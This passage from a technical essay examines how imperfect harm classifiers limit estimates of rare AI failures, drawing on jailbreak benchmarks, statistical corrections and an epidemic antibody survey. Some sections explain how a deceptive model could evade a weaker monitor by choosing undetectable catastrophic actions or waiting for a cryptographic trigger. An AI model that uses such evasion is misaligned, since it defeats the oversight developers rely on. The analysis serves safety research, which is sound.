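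The Center assumes that developers can find a useful model that almost never triggers the classifier. This is a weaker requirement than a classifier that is this accurate on ordinary outputs. If the classifier wrongly flags some kind of chemical plant, for example, the assistant can learn to propose a different design. The false-positive rate in the argument is the rate for a model trained to avoid triggering the classifier, and it could be far lower than the same classifier's rate on text from elsewhere.

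Angell and colleagues estimated 5.0 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 and one harmful question, which is still five million times higher than 10⁻¹⁸. An engineering assistant also can't keep false alarms rare by giving the same refusal every time, because its outputs have to be long and varied, which gives the classifier many more opportunities to make a mistake.

In the training scheme that Neyman describes, one process searches for a distribution of inputs that makes the flagged probability as high as possible, while another trains the model to lower that probability. The search will find inputs that make the model dangerous, and also inputs that lead a harmless model to produce outputs the classifier wrongly flags. If these false positives are easier to produce, the search will concentrate on them. The relevant false-positive rate is therefore the rate on the worst inputs the search can find, which could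 be much higher than the average rate. Training can then remove the false positives that the search finds, but the argument holds only if this process eventually removes nearly all of them without making the model useless.

### Catastrophes that the classifier can't see

The Center acknowledges that it doesn't know how to build a suitable classifier. Its default proposal is to use a weaker AI system, which the developers trust, to examine the stronger system's actions. To make up for being weaker, the trusted system could think for longer, question the other about each part of its plan, check the answers for inconsistencies, and run experiments to verify the stronger system's claims. It could also conservatively flag any part of an action that it doesn't understand.

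The Center names two conditions under which even this arrangement would fail. One is that the weaker system has no chance of detecting some catastrophic actions, and the stronger model knows which ones. A deceptive model could then take those actions and still look benign. If the chance of detection were merely low, the estimate would be inaccurate, but the deceptive model could still be distinguished from a benign one.

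The model's knowledge matters because it determines which failures occur. Suppose a deceptive model has ten ways of causing a catastrophe, and the classifier never detects nine of them and detects the tenth one time in a thousand. If the model can't tell them apart and picks at random, the classifier's recall on its failures is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times what the argument requires. If the model knows the classifier's weaknesses, it will use only the nine ways that are never detected, and the recall will be zero.

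This is also why the author's reply referred to the chance of catching *any particular* catastrophe. An average recall of one in a million could mean that every failure has a one-in-a-million chance of detection, or that the classifier always catches one rare kind and never catches anything else. Both give the same estimate at first, but in the second case, training against the classifier would remove only the rare kind. The requirement must therefore hold for each kind of catastrophe the model could cause.

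The other condition is that false alarms are more common than a deceptive model's slips during training. The Center compares this to image classifiers, which attackers can often fool into giving almost any answer by slightly changing a picture. Similarly, the weaker system may misclassify some harmless actions as catastrophic, and some inputs may lead even a benign model to take those actions. The fourth row of the table shows this situation, where the developers can't distinguish the deceptive model from the benign one.

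A classifier that flags whatever it doesn't understand can catch a catastrophic action hidden in an incomprehensible piece of code, so it misses only those that it wrongly treats as understood. But it also raises more false alarms, because a capable assistant will often have good reasons to suggest things that a weaker classifier can't follow. The developers can accept the extra false alarms, which hide the difference between models, or train the assistant to suggest only what the classifier understands, which may lose much of the benefit of a stronger model.

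A deceptive model could defeat the comparison without fooling the classifier. The Center acknowledges that a model might behave well until it receives a specific signal, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will eventually solve. If the solution is a particular string of 1,000 random bits, a guess has about one chance in 10³⁰¹ of being right. Even if the classifier had perfect recall, the model's failure probability on any inputs that the testers can generate would be far below any plausible false-positive rate, although it might be close to 1 once the solution became public. The Center hopes to handle such cases by using the model's own information about its future inputs, which is a separate unsolved problem.

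### Why the Center put the classifier second

The Center doesn't prioritize better classifiers because it thinks researchers are more likely to fail at estimating the probability of a specified catastrophe than at finding a specification worth estimating. This order makes sense because the plan needs both, and perfecting the specification would be of little use if estimating the probability turned out to be impossible. But this reasoning isn't evidence that the classifier problem is easy, and it offers little reassurance to someone who can already estimate the probability of rare flags by importance sampling and wants to know what the result means.

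The Center's main hope for the classifier is mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces a normal-looking result in an abnormal way. An action might look benign because it is benign, or because the model selected it to look that way. A classifier given only the action may be unable to tell these cases apart. But the computation inside the model should differ, and a method that could recognise the difference would detect the failures on which an ordinary classifier has zero recall. It would help less with a harmful action that looks benign by accident, because the model would not be trying to conceal anything.

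The Center's priorities are much the same in its more recent statements. Neyman writes that a smarter model could work out how to fool the classifier even if the engineering were very good. He believes the Center's research can address this, but treats the problem as mostly outside the scope of his update, which is about estimating probabilities more efficiently than random sampling. In his October 2025 talk, Hilton likewise takes the definition of the catastrophe as given and describes using the estimates to select models that don't cause it.

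*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal view of the Alignment Research Center's work, describes the plan as training a model until the estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. The plan needs a mathematically defined function that scores how good the model's outputs are, and the researcher calls finding one the most neglected part of the agenda. He lists mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and says it has mostly been set aside for now. He thinks it would cure deceptive alignment if it worked, but no one has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and he says he can't begin to explain how it would work. Many of his colleagues are more optimistic.

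In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the Center's executive director estimates a chance of about 10 per cent that the Center will reach its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically, extend the methods to real-world data, and use the explanations to make good estimates; they don't include a reliable classifier. The director expects that explanations would help define better training objectives, but says the Center has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the bottleneck.

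In the same essay, the director writes that people who are optimistic about monitoring AI systems still typically expect it to stop working once humans can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out to them. No one knows when that will happen. If it does, people will also be unable to label the failures they need to measure a classifier's recall.

### What recall each use of the estimate needs

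David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Center who has become sceptical of the approach, distinguishes two uses of a low-probability estimate. A developer can treat it as the real probability of a catastrophe, for instance in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy), or only as a number to reduce during training. He separates the two because a real probability has to refer to the inputs the model will receive in use, which are very hard to describe accurately, while a training signal can come from any distribution on which the model looks dangerous. He finds the training use more promising, but thinks a complete solution would eventually need real probabilities to bound the risk.

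The distinction matters just as much for recall, and the Center's argument was about neither use exactly. It was about comparing models.

A classifier with tiny recall can still show which of two models is worse when their failure probabilities are many orders of magnitude apart. Its recall can even differ greatly between the models, as long as the worse model's caught failures outnumber the false alarms. When the probabilities are closer, low recall on the worse model can make it look safer. Suppose one model fails once in a million outputs and another once in ten million. If the classifier catches 5 per cent of the worse model's failures and 90 per cent of the better one's, the flagged probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 9 × 10⁻⁸, which reverses the ranking. So the Center's argument doesn't justify using a weak classifier to rank two ordinary models that are both fairly safe.

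A flagged probability well above the false-positive rate is good evidence that something is wrong with a model, whatever the classifier's recall. A flagged probability near zero is less informative, because both a benign model and a deceptive model whose failures the classifier can't detect would produce it. A developer who tests many candidates and keeps the one with the lowest estimate will favour both kinds of model. To conclude that a model is safe, the developer needs some assurance that the classifier's recall on that model's failures is above zero.

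For bounding risk, the value of the recall matters, because the upper bound on p is q divided by the lowest recall that the developer can guarantee. A guaranteed recall of one in a million still gives a bound of 10⁻¹² if q is 10⁻¹⁸. But if q is 10⁻⁹ because of false alarms, the bound is only 10⁻³, which would allow a million failures a day at a billion outputs a day. With a guaranteed recall of 0.9, the same q would give a bound of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, or roughly one failure a day. This improvement in recall lowers the bound by a factor of nearly a million, though it made almost no difference to the comparison between the two models.

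The Center's low requirement is easy for a classifier to meet, but it is also hard to verify. A hundred known failures are enough to show that a classifier catches most failures, if the hundred are typical of the failures that matter. To distinguish a recall of one in a million from a recall of zero, a tester would have to see at least one failure caught, and a 95 per cent chance of that requires about three million known failures. Even then, the result would be an average over the tester's examples, which is weak evidence about recall on a model that chooses its failures to avoid detection.

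**Tracking a trend.** A developer who only wants to know whether a model is getting safer can work with low recall, as long as it stays the same. Suppose training lowers q from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻²¹. The model has become a thousand times safer if recall is still one in a million, but its failure probability hasn't changed if recall has fallen to one in a billion. The estimate alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, and training on the classifier's verdicts is one of the most likely ways to make recall fall. To treat a lower estimate as a sign of a safer model, the developer therefore needs evidence that recall fell by a smaller factor than q did.

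## How often do current harm classifiers err?

Researchers usually measure a classifier's recall by provoking a model with jailbreaks or openly harmful requests and having people label the answers. In recent tests of this kind, classifiers missed between about a tenth and a quarter of the harmful answers. The share of harmless answers they wrongly flagged ranged from zero to more than a third. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers chose the answers and who labelled them.

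### Two jailbreak benchmarks

MLCommons is an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models 264 harmful requests, first as written and then disguised by jailbreaks. Their classifier, an ensemble of language models, checks whether the response is a refusal, decodes any encoded text, and scores what remains from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and on whether it gives usable help. For most kinds of harm, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

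To test the ensemble, human reviewers labelled 859 responses that twelve models had given to jailbroken versions of 15 requests. Nine people read the same 40 responses, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. The ensemble missed 16.4 per cent of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9 per cent of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss few unsafe responses, which raises the number of false positives. They also used the same labelled responses to choose this ensemble from several candidates, so it may do worse on new responses.

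These error rates can't both hold for the benchmark's own responses. If they did, the flagged probability q would lie between the false-positive rate of 37.9 per cent, its value when no response is a failure, and the recall of 83.6 per cent, its value when every response is. But the ensemble flagged only 11.08 per cent of the responses to plain requests and 18.65 per cent of those to jailbroken ones.

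If recall on the plain requests is above 11.08 per cent, the false-positive rate on them is at most 11.08 per cent. The ensemble flagged 3 of the 192 responses to requests about violent crime, or 1.56 per cent. At a false-positive rate of 37.9 per cent, it would have flagged about 73.

The most likely reason is that all the labelled responses came from jailbreaks. Jailbreaks often produce encoded text, stories and other formats that are hard to judge, whereas a plain harmful request usually gets a plain refusal. That doesn't explain why the figure for jailbroken requests is also too low. Fifteen requests may be too few to represent 264, and Maple and colleagues found that the labels seemed to depend more on which model wrote a response than on who read it.

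They warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise, and grade most models relative to a reference model instead. But the top grade requires that at most 0.1 per cent of a model's responses be flagged. A model that never gave an unsafe response would still miss that grade if the classifier wrongly flagged more than 0.1 per cent of its responses.

The research organisation FAR.AI built a classifier that errs in the opposite direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested jailbreaks that seek help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The classifier uses GPT-5.4-mini to give each response three scores, for how fully it complies, how relevant it is to the request, and how many items it contains from a list of harmful details. It flags a response only if all three scores reach their thresholds,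 so one low score is enough for it to miss a harmful response.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team (people who attack models to find weaknesses), none of them a subject-matter expert, labelled 600 responses. At first the classifier appeared to miss 74 of 260 failures, or 28.5 per cent, and to flag 10 of 340 harmless responses, or 2.9 per cent. Reviewers then reread the 84 responses on which the classifier and the first labeller disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and changed 18 of the labels. This lowered the rates to 23.6 and 2.3 per cent. The review could only reduce the number of errors, because any response that the classifier and the first labeller both got wrong was not reread and still counts as correct.

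| | Failures missed | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 0 of 20 |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 0 of 92 |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 (26.9%) | 1 of 85 (1.2%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 2 of 91 (2.2%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 85 (24.7%) | 4 of 87 (4.6%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 37 of 161 (23.0%) | 2 of 67 (3.0%) |
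| GPT-5.5 | no failures | 2 of 100 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no failures | 0 of 100 |

The classifier's miss rate was three times as high for biology failures as for cyber failures, but the samples are small. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 23 to 46 per cent for biology and 5 to 24 per cent for cyber.

The last two rows matter most for estimating rare failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no failures in 200 responses, so recall cannot be calculated for either model. The first round of labels included five failures by GPT-5.5, all missed by the classifier, but the reviewers reread them and decided that all five were harmless. This changed the classifier's recall on GPT-5.5 from zero to undefined. The classifier flagged only two GPT-5.5 responses, both wrongly, so the measured failure rate of 2 per cent consisted entirely of false positives.

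### How the sample changes the rate

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two annotators labelled 100 responses that GPT-4o-mini had flagged and 100 that it had passed. They judged 112 of the 200 harmful and agreed with the classifier on 93 per cent. The classifier therefore missed 13 of the 112 harmful responses, or about 12 per cent, and wrongly flagged one harmless response.

That rate applies only to a sample in which half the responses are flagged. If the classifier flagged a tenth of all responses, there would be 900 unflagged responses for every 100 flagged ones. If 13 per cent of the unflagged responses were harmful, as in the sample, the classifier would miss 117 failures and catch 99, a miss rate of 54 per cent.

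The same applies to Timm and colleagues' figures for Gemini and Grok, the two models that produced all the failures in their final labels. They chose 400 responses from these models to balance flagged and unflagged ones. The classifier did not flag 206 of them, and 58 of those were failures, which was 23.6 per cent of all the failures in the sample. If the classifier flagged only a tenth of the two models' responses, and the failure rate among unflagged responses stayed the same, it would miss over 70 per cent of the failures.

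Published error rates can also use all responses as the denominator, instead of only the harmful or only the harmless ones. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-negative rate of 9.6 per cent, which is 26 misses out of all 270 labelled responses. The other published figures imply that about 195 of the 270 were harmful, so the classifier missed about 13 per cent of them. The reported false-positive rate of 3.7 per cent is also a share of all 270 responses. The classifier wrongly flagged ten of the roughly 75 harmless responses, or about 13 per cent.

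### Guard classifiers and content filters

Developers who check outputs in bulk often use cheaper models built for the purpose. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these classifiers on WildGuardTest, a public set of responses with human labels. For each one, it set aside the 19.4 per cent of responses on which the classifier was least confident, since a developer could send those to a stronger model.

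Of 267 harmful responses, the commercial classifier Jev confidently passed 30 (11.2 per cent). Two open guard classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently passed 29 (10.9 per cent) and 33 (12.4 per cent). The classifiers missed many of the same responses. These counts include only confident misses, so a developer who relied on the classifier alone should expect at least as many. Requiring more confidence cut Jev's misses to 1.9 per cent but left 63 per cent of all responses for the stronger model to check.

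Jev confidently flagged none of the 1,342 harmless responses. The 95 per cent upper limit on its rate of confident false positives is therefore about 3 in 1,342, or 0.2 per cent. That limit is over 2,000 times a failure probability of one in a million, so even this result doesn't show that a developer could use Jev's raw flags to measure a risk that small.

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six filters on 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics. For example, it paired a request for bomb-making instructions with a request for a history of bomb technology.

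| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation API | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 46% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 98% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged every prompt, so its perfect recall doesn't show that it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. LlamaGuard looks much better at recognising harmful requests, which is what the table measures. These rates can't be used as estimates of recall on model failures, because a model may refuse a harmful request or give a dangerous answer to an innocent one.

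### When people disagree about the label

When a human label is wrong and the classifier is right, the measured error rate still includes a classifier error. This matters most when failures are rare. Suppose that 10,000 outputs contain ten failures, and that a labeller finds all ten but also marks one in 200 harmless outputs as harmful. The labeller then records about 60 failures. A perfect classifier would flag only the ten real ones, so its measured recall would be 17 per cent. The five apparent misses on GPT-5.5 were a small example of this.

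Researchers often report agreement between two labellers as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Timm and colleagues had a second person label a fifth of their responses and found a kappa of 0.80. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports 0.69 for its two safety experts. MLCommons' nine reviewers had a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict, but 0.54 on whether a response treated the harm as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave usable help.

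Agreement was far lower (kappa = 0.21) when Lee and colleagues had two annotators label 200 responses from the end of a model's safety training. The sample included 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and another classifier had flagged. Twenty of these count as failures if one annotator's vote is enough, eight if a designated annotator decides, and none if both have to agree. Safety training may remove the obvious failures first and leave the ones that people can't agree on, in which case labels would become less reliable as models improve.

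Some researchers exclude responses that are hard to label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses and still considered 108 ambiguous after discussing their disagreements. On the other 132, GPT-4o matched the human label 103 times (78%) and Llama-Guard 102 times (77%). The sample was chosen to include many responses on which classifiers disagreed, so both would probably do better on a random sample. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese questions and answers, has a separate label for disputed responses and excludes them from each model's unsafe rate. Excluding disputed cases makes an error rate easier to define, but the rate then doesn't cover those cases, some of which may be real failures.

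Labellers and classifiers can also apply different definitions of harm. In *RASET* (2026), three people labelled 150 responses, and several classifiers had high false-positive rates, largely because they flagged garbled or useless text. A stricter rule that counted only the most detailed answers as harmful eliminated the false positives but missed less detailed harmful responses. Timm and colleagues told their labellers to mark a response as unsuccessful if it gave dangerous help with a different task from the one requested. This makes sense for measuring whether a jailbreak worked, but the same response would count as a safety failure in an estimate of the probability of harm.

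### From test prompts to ordinary use

A classifier's recall can change when only the attack changes. Xin and colleagues ran several jailbreaks on the same model, Mistral-7B, with the same harmful goals. Three of the attacks worked on 98 or 99 per cent of the goals, according to GPT-4. If GPT-4 was right, the share of their outputs that a filter flagged is close to its recall. OpenAI's moderation API flagged 94 per cent of the outputs from one attack, 47 per cent from another and 34 per cent from the third. LlamaGuard flagged 99, 81 and 69 per cent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares classifiers with human labels across attacks and models, likewise finds that classifiers that do well on standard harmful requests can do poorly on attacks.

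Ordinary use differs from all of these tests, because most requests are harmless and have nothing to do with danger. The false-positive rate should therefore be much lower. Suppose that 1 per cent of harmless outputs concern sensitive topics, where the classifier flags 6 per cent, and that it flags one in 100,000 of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is

0.01 × 0.06 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.0006,

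or about 0.06 per cent. This is a hundredth of the rate on sensitive topics, but still 600 times a failure probability of one in a million. Almost all the false positives come from the sensitive 1 per cent, so a small change in the number of such requests would change the overall rate.

It is harder to say whether recall would be higher or lower in ordinary use. Without a jailbreak, a harmful answer is more likely to be in plain language, which should make it easier to recognise, but the request may give no hint of danger. For example, a model might recommend a lethal combination of medicines to someone who asked about a headache, or an AI agent might delete a database during routine maintenance. Most of the labelled failures above are answers to people who asked for something harmful, so they are little evidence of recall on failures like these.

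### When grading errors outnumber real failures

Coding benchmarks show the effect of false positives when models rarely fail. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects, and automated tests check whether each fix is correct. The benchmark measures coding ability rather than harm, but its tests act as a classifier, with a wrong fix as the failure and a failed test as the flag. A test that rejects a correct fix therefore produces a false positive.

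OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 to get rid of such tests. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 of the 500, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent) had tests that reject correct solutions.

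Most of the problems that o3 kept failing had faulty tests. That doesn't prove that most of its failed attempts were correct, because a model can also write a wrong fix for a problem with a faulty test. The 59.4 per cent also doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. Because o3 could solve those reliably, their tests must accept at least some correct fixes. As a model improves, it stops failing the problems with sound tests, so problems with faulty tests make up a growing share of those it still fails.

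The 82 problems are 16.4 per cent of the benchmark, so if their tests rejected every correct fix, a model that never made a mistake would still have that measured failure rate. In practice, a model can score better by reproducing the original programmers' fix, which the tests accept. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, so part of any further fall in the measured failure rate could come from remembered solutions.

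OpenAI's engineers could find these errors because they knew which problems o3 had failed. Wrong fixes that passed the tests correspond to a harm classifier's misses, and the audit would not have found them.

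## Can a known error rate be corrected for?

If a tester knows the classifier's recall r and false-positive rate α, the formula q = rp + α(1 − p) has only one unknown left. Solving for it gives

p = (q − α)/(r − α).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test. The numerator removes the false positives, and dividing by r − α, which is Youden's J, makes up for the misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

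It works well when failures are fairly common. Suppose a classifier flags 640 of 10,000 outputs, so q is 6.4 per cent. On a calibration set of 1,000 failures and 1,000 harmless outputs, it flags 900 of the failures and 20 of the harmless outputs, so r is 0.9 and α is 0.02. The corrected failure probability is

(0.064 − 0.02)/(0.9 − 0.02) = 0.05.

All three measured rates have some sampling error. If the tester classifies n outputs and the calibration set has m₀ harmless outputs and m₁ failures, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

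[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² α(1 − α)/m₀ + p² r(1 − r)/m₁] ÷ J².

The corrected estimate here has a standard error of 0.56 percentage points and a 95 per cent interval from 3.9 to 6.1 per cent. The interval around the raw rate, from 5.9 to 6.9 per cent, excludes the true value of 5 per cent. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with r = 0.7 and α = 0.1. Their corrected intervals contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time at every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent. At all but a few failure rates, intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it.

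In the example, uncertainty about α causes about three-quarters of the variance and uncertainty about r only 1 per cent. The formula multiplies the first by (1 − p)² and the second by p², so uncertainty about recall barely widens the interval when failures are uncommon. A tester can therefore minimise sampling error by using most of the labels on harmless outputs, but this leaves few for finding out what the classifier misses.

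### Why the variance grows as 1/J²

Dividing by J multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J, and so multiplies the variance by 1/J². The standard error grows by only 14 per cent when J = 0.88, as above, but tenfold when J = 0.1.

In Fiedler's biology questions, for example, a failure is a wrong answer and the classifier is Mistral Large. It flagged 34.8 per cent of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 25.4 per cent of its right ones, so J was 0.094. For Qwen 2.5 the figures were 39.5 and 1.2 per cent, and J was 0.382. Dividing by J multiplies the same sampling error in q − α by 2.6 for Qwen and by more than ten for Gemma. Gemma got 23.4 per cent of the questions wrong, but the corrected estimate, using calibration labels from Gemma's own answers, had a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 100 per cent.

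A good harm classifier doesn't have this problem. With r = 0.9 and α = 0.001, J is 0.899, and dividing by it only slightly increases the error in the estimate. When failures are rare, the difficulty is in the numerator, q − α, because q and α are almost equal.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Epidemiologists faced this difficulty early in the coronavirus pandemic. In April 2020, researchers at Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 of them, or 1.5 per cent, tested positive. In earlier trials, the test had given 2 false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected and had detected 103 of 122 known infections. So α was about 0.5 per cent and r about 84 per cent, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a prevalence of 1.2 per cent.

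The researchers also adjusted for differences between their sample and the county's population, and reported a range of 2.5 to 4.2 per cent. That range implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the county had recorded, and a fatality rate of 0.12 to 0.2 per cent. Studies of other outbreaks had estimated a fatality rate of 0.5 to 1 per cent.

Gelman and Carpenter (2020) showed in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* that the survey could not support this conclusion. Two false positives among 401 people are consistent with a false-positive rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 1.8 per cent. At 1.5 per cent, false positives alone would account for all 50 positive tests. Above that, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a negative prevalence, which is impossible.

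Gelman and Carpenter avoided negative values by estimating the prevalence, r and α together and restricting each to between 0 and 1. Their Bayesian analysis starts from a range of plausible values for each quantity and uses the data to narrow it. Without the demographic adjustment, they estimated a prevalence between 0 and 1.8 per cent, so the survey was compatible with almost no one having been infected.

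The Stanford researchers then collected more calibration data, with 16 false positives among 3,324 uninfected people and 130 detections among 157 infected people. Their revised interval for prevalence was 0.7 to 1.8 per cent, or 1.3 to 4.7 per cent after demographic adjustment, according to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*. These intervals seemed to exclude zero, but they relied on pooling 13 studies of false positives and three of recall, which makes sense only if the test had the same error rates in every study.

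The test's false positive rate probably wasn't the same in every study. Gelman's blog post *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) lists one study that found no false positives in 1,102 samples and another that found four in 150. At the second rate, testing 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 89 positives, well over the 50 that the Stanford survey found.

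When Gelman and Carpenter let the error rates differ between studies, the interval for the prevalence widened to between 0 and 16 per cent. The upper end is far above the 1.5 per cent who tested positive in the Santa Clara survey because recall was so uncertain. With only three studies, they couldn't rule out that the test had missed nearly all the infections. To get a useful interval, they had to assume that error rates vary only modestly from study to study, which gave 0.1 to 2.1 per cent. A slightly different version of that assumption in Gelman's blog post gave 0.3 to 2.4 per cent.

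Testing more residents would have helped very little, because most of the uncertainty was about the test. Uncertainty about its false positive rate lowered the lower end of the interval to zero, and uncertainty about its recall raised the upper end. The upper end matters more for a catastrophic failure, and in Santa Clara an assumption about recall reduced it from 16 per cent to 2 per cent.

### When failures are far rarer than false positives

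In Santa Clara, the prevalence was probably about twice the false-positive rate. Correction is much harder for an AI model with p = 10⁻⁶ and a classifier with α = 0.001, because failures are a thousand times rarer than false positives. With r = 0.9, q is 0.0010009, and the tester has to recover p from the difference of 0.0000009 between q and α.

Suppose the tester knows r and α exactly and classifies a million outputs. The expected number of flags is 1,000.9, with a standard deviation of about 32. The corrected estimate is negative whenever there are fewer than 1,000 flags, which happens nearly half the time. Lee and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. A zero is not evidence that the model never fails, because when the estimate is about zero, the upper end of the interval is still about 7 × 10⁻⁵, or 70 times the true failure probability.

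Classifying more outputs would shrink this error, and importance sampling might do so more cheaply, but the tester doesn't know α exactly. To measure α with a standard error of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is half of p, the number of labelled harmless outputs would have to be

m₀ = α(1 − α)/(5 × 10⁻⁷)² ≈ 4 × 10⁹.

Even four billion labels wouldn't be enough to distinguish an estimate of 10⁻⁶ statistically from zero. If the tester measured q equally precisely, the combined standard error would be about 8 × 10⁻⁷. The number of labels needed also grows a hundredfold when p falls tenfold, so for p = 10⁻⁷ it would be 400 billion.

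Labelling four billion random outputs from the model would turn up about 4,000 failures, enough to estimate p to within about 2 per cent without using the classifier. Estimating p by counting failures, with a standard error of half of p, would take only four million labels. Measuring α with the same standard error takes α/p times as many labels, which here is a thousand times as many.

Lee and colleagues work out in general when a given number of human labels is better spent on calibrating a classifier than on counting failures directly. With many labels and an unlimited supply of classified outputs, the classifier gives the more precise estimate only if

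p(1 − p)J² ≥ (1 − p)α(1 − α) + p r(1 − r).

For r = 0.9 and α = 0.001, this condition holds when p is above about 0.0014. At p = 10⁻⁶, the corrected estimate has over 1,200 times the variance of a direct count. Even for common events, the condition can be hard to meet. Lee and colleagues checked seven language models against human votes on which of two chatbots had answered better, and none met it. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

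A tester can avoid measuring α by reading flagged outputs to estimate rp, then dividing by r to get p. At these error rates, about 10,000 labels are enough for a rough estimate, instead of billions, because every label goes to a flagged output. In a random sample of harmless outputs, only one in a thousand is a false positive, so most of the labels add very little information.

So false positives can be corrected for even when failures are quite rare, as long as the classifier produces enough true flags to count. Correcting for misses would be easier still if we had a random sample of the failures that the model would produce in use. If the classifier flagged 90 of 100 such failures, r would be 0.9 with a standard error of 0.03, which would add an error of only about 3 per cent to p. But a model that almost never fails produces too few failures for such a sample, so the known failures have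 to come from somewhere else.

### Labelling the model's own outputs

Prediction-powered inference avoids using r and α altogether. The tester draws a random sample of m outputs from the model under test, has people label them, and compares their labels with the classifier's. The estimate is

p ≈ q + (failures − flags)/m,

where both counts come from the labelled sample.

In the earlier example, the failure rate is 5 per cent, so a labelled sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about 50 failures. The classifier would flag 45 of them and 19 harmless outputs, 64 in total. The correction is (50 − 64)/1,000, or −1.4 percentage points, which reduces the raw rate of 6.4 per cent to 5. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 0.55 points, compared with 0.69 for an estimate from the 1,000 labelled outputs alone.

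Because the method doesn't divide by J, it copes better with a weak classifier. A refined version, called PPI++, also decides how much to rely on the classifier. It starts from the share of failures in the labelled sample and adds

λ × (q − share of flags in the labelled sample).

The weight λ depends on how strongly flags correlate with failures in the labelled sample. If the correlation is close to zero, so is λ, and the estimate is based almost entirely on the count of labelled failures.

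Chen and colleagues compared these methods in theory and in simulations. They proved that in large samples, even the simple version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimator unless the classifier is perfect, and that no standard method is more precise than PPI++ with the best weight. When J was 0.2, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. They also tested the methods on human votes comparing answers from Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, using a tenth of the votes as the labelled sample. For the share of votes that Claude won, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide.

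All of this concerns common events. The simulations used values of p from 0.1 to 0.9, and the labelled samples of about 20 to 200 outputs nearly always contained examples of both kinds.

With p = 10⁻⁶, a sample of 10,000 labelled outputs has a 99 per cent chance of containing no failures. It would contain about ten false positives, so the correction subtracts roughly ten in 10,000, which is another estimate of α. That estimate has a standard error of about 3 × 10⁻⁴, or 300 times p. A sample without failures also looks the same whether the classifier catches 90 per cent of failures or none, so the correction can't make up for misses. Prediction-powered inference is still unbiased, but only because in rare cases the sample contains a failure that the classifier missed, which raises the estimate by 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the true value.

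If the labelled sample contains no failures, PPI++ estimates a failure rate of exactly zero, however many outputs the classifier has flagged elsewhere. Flags and failures have no measurable relationship in such a sample, so λ is zero and the estimate is just the share of labelled failures, which is also zero. The usual formula for the standard error gives zero as well, so the confidence interval has no width. A tester who reported that interval would be claiming certainty on the basis of 10,000 labels, which can rule out only failure probabilities above about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

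### Putting limits on the classifier's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) tries to get more out of a small number of labels by finding the values of p, r and α that best explain the labelled and unlabelled outputs together, while keeping r and α within limits. Without limits, a fit based on few labels can produce implausible error rates. The limits prevent this and make the estimate more stable, but they bias it if they exclude the true values.

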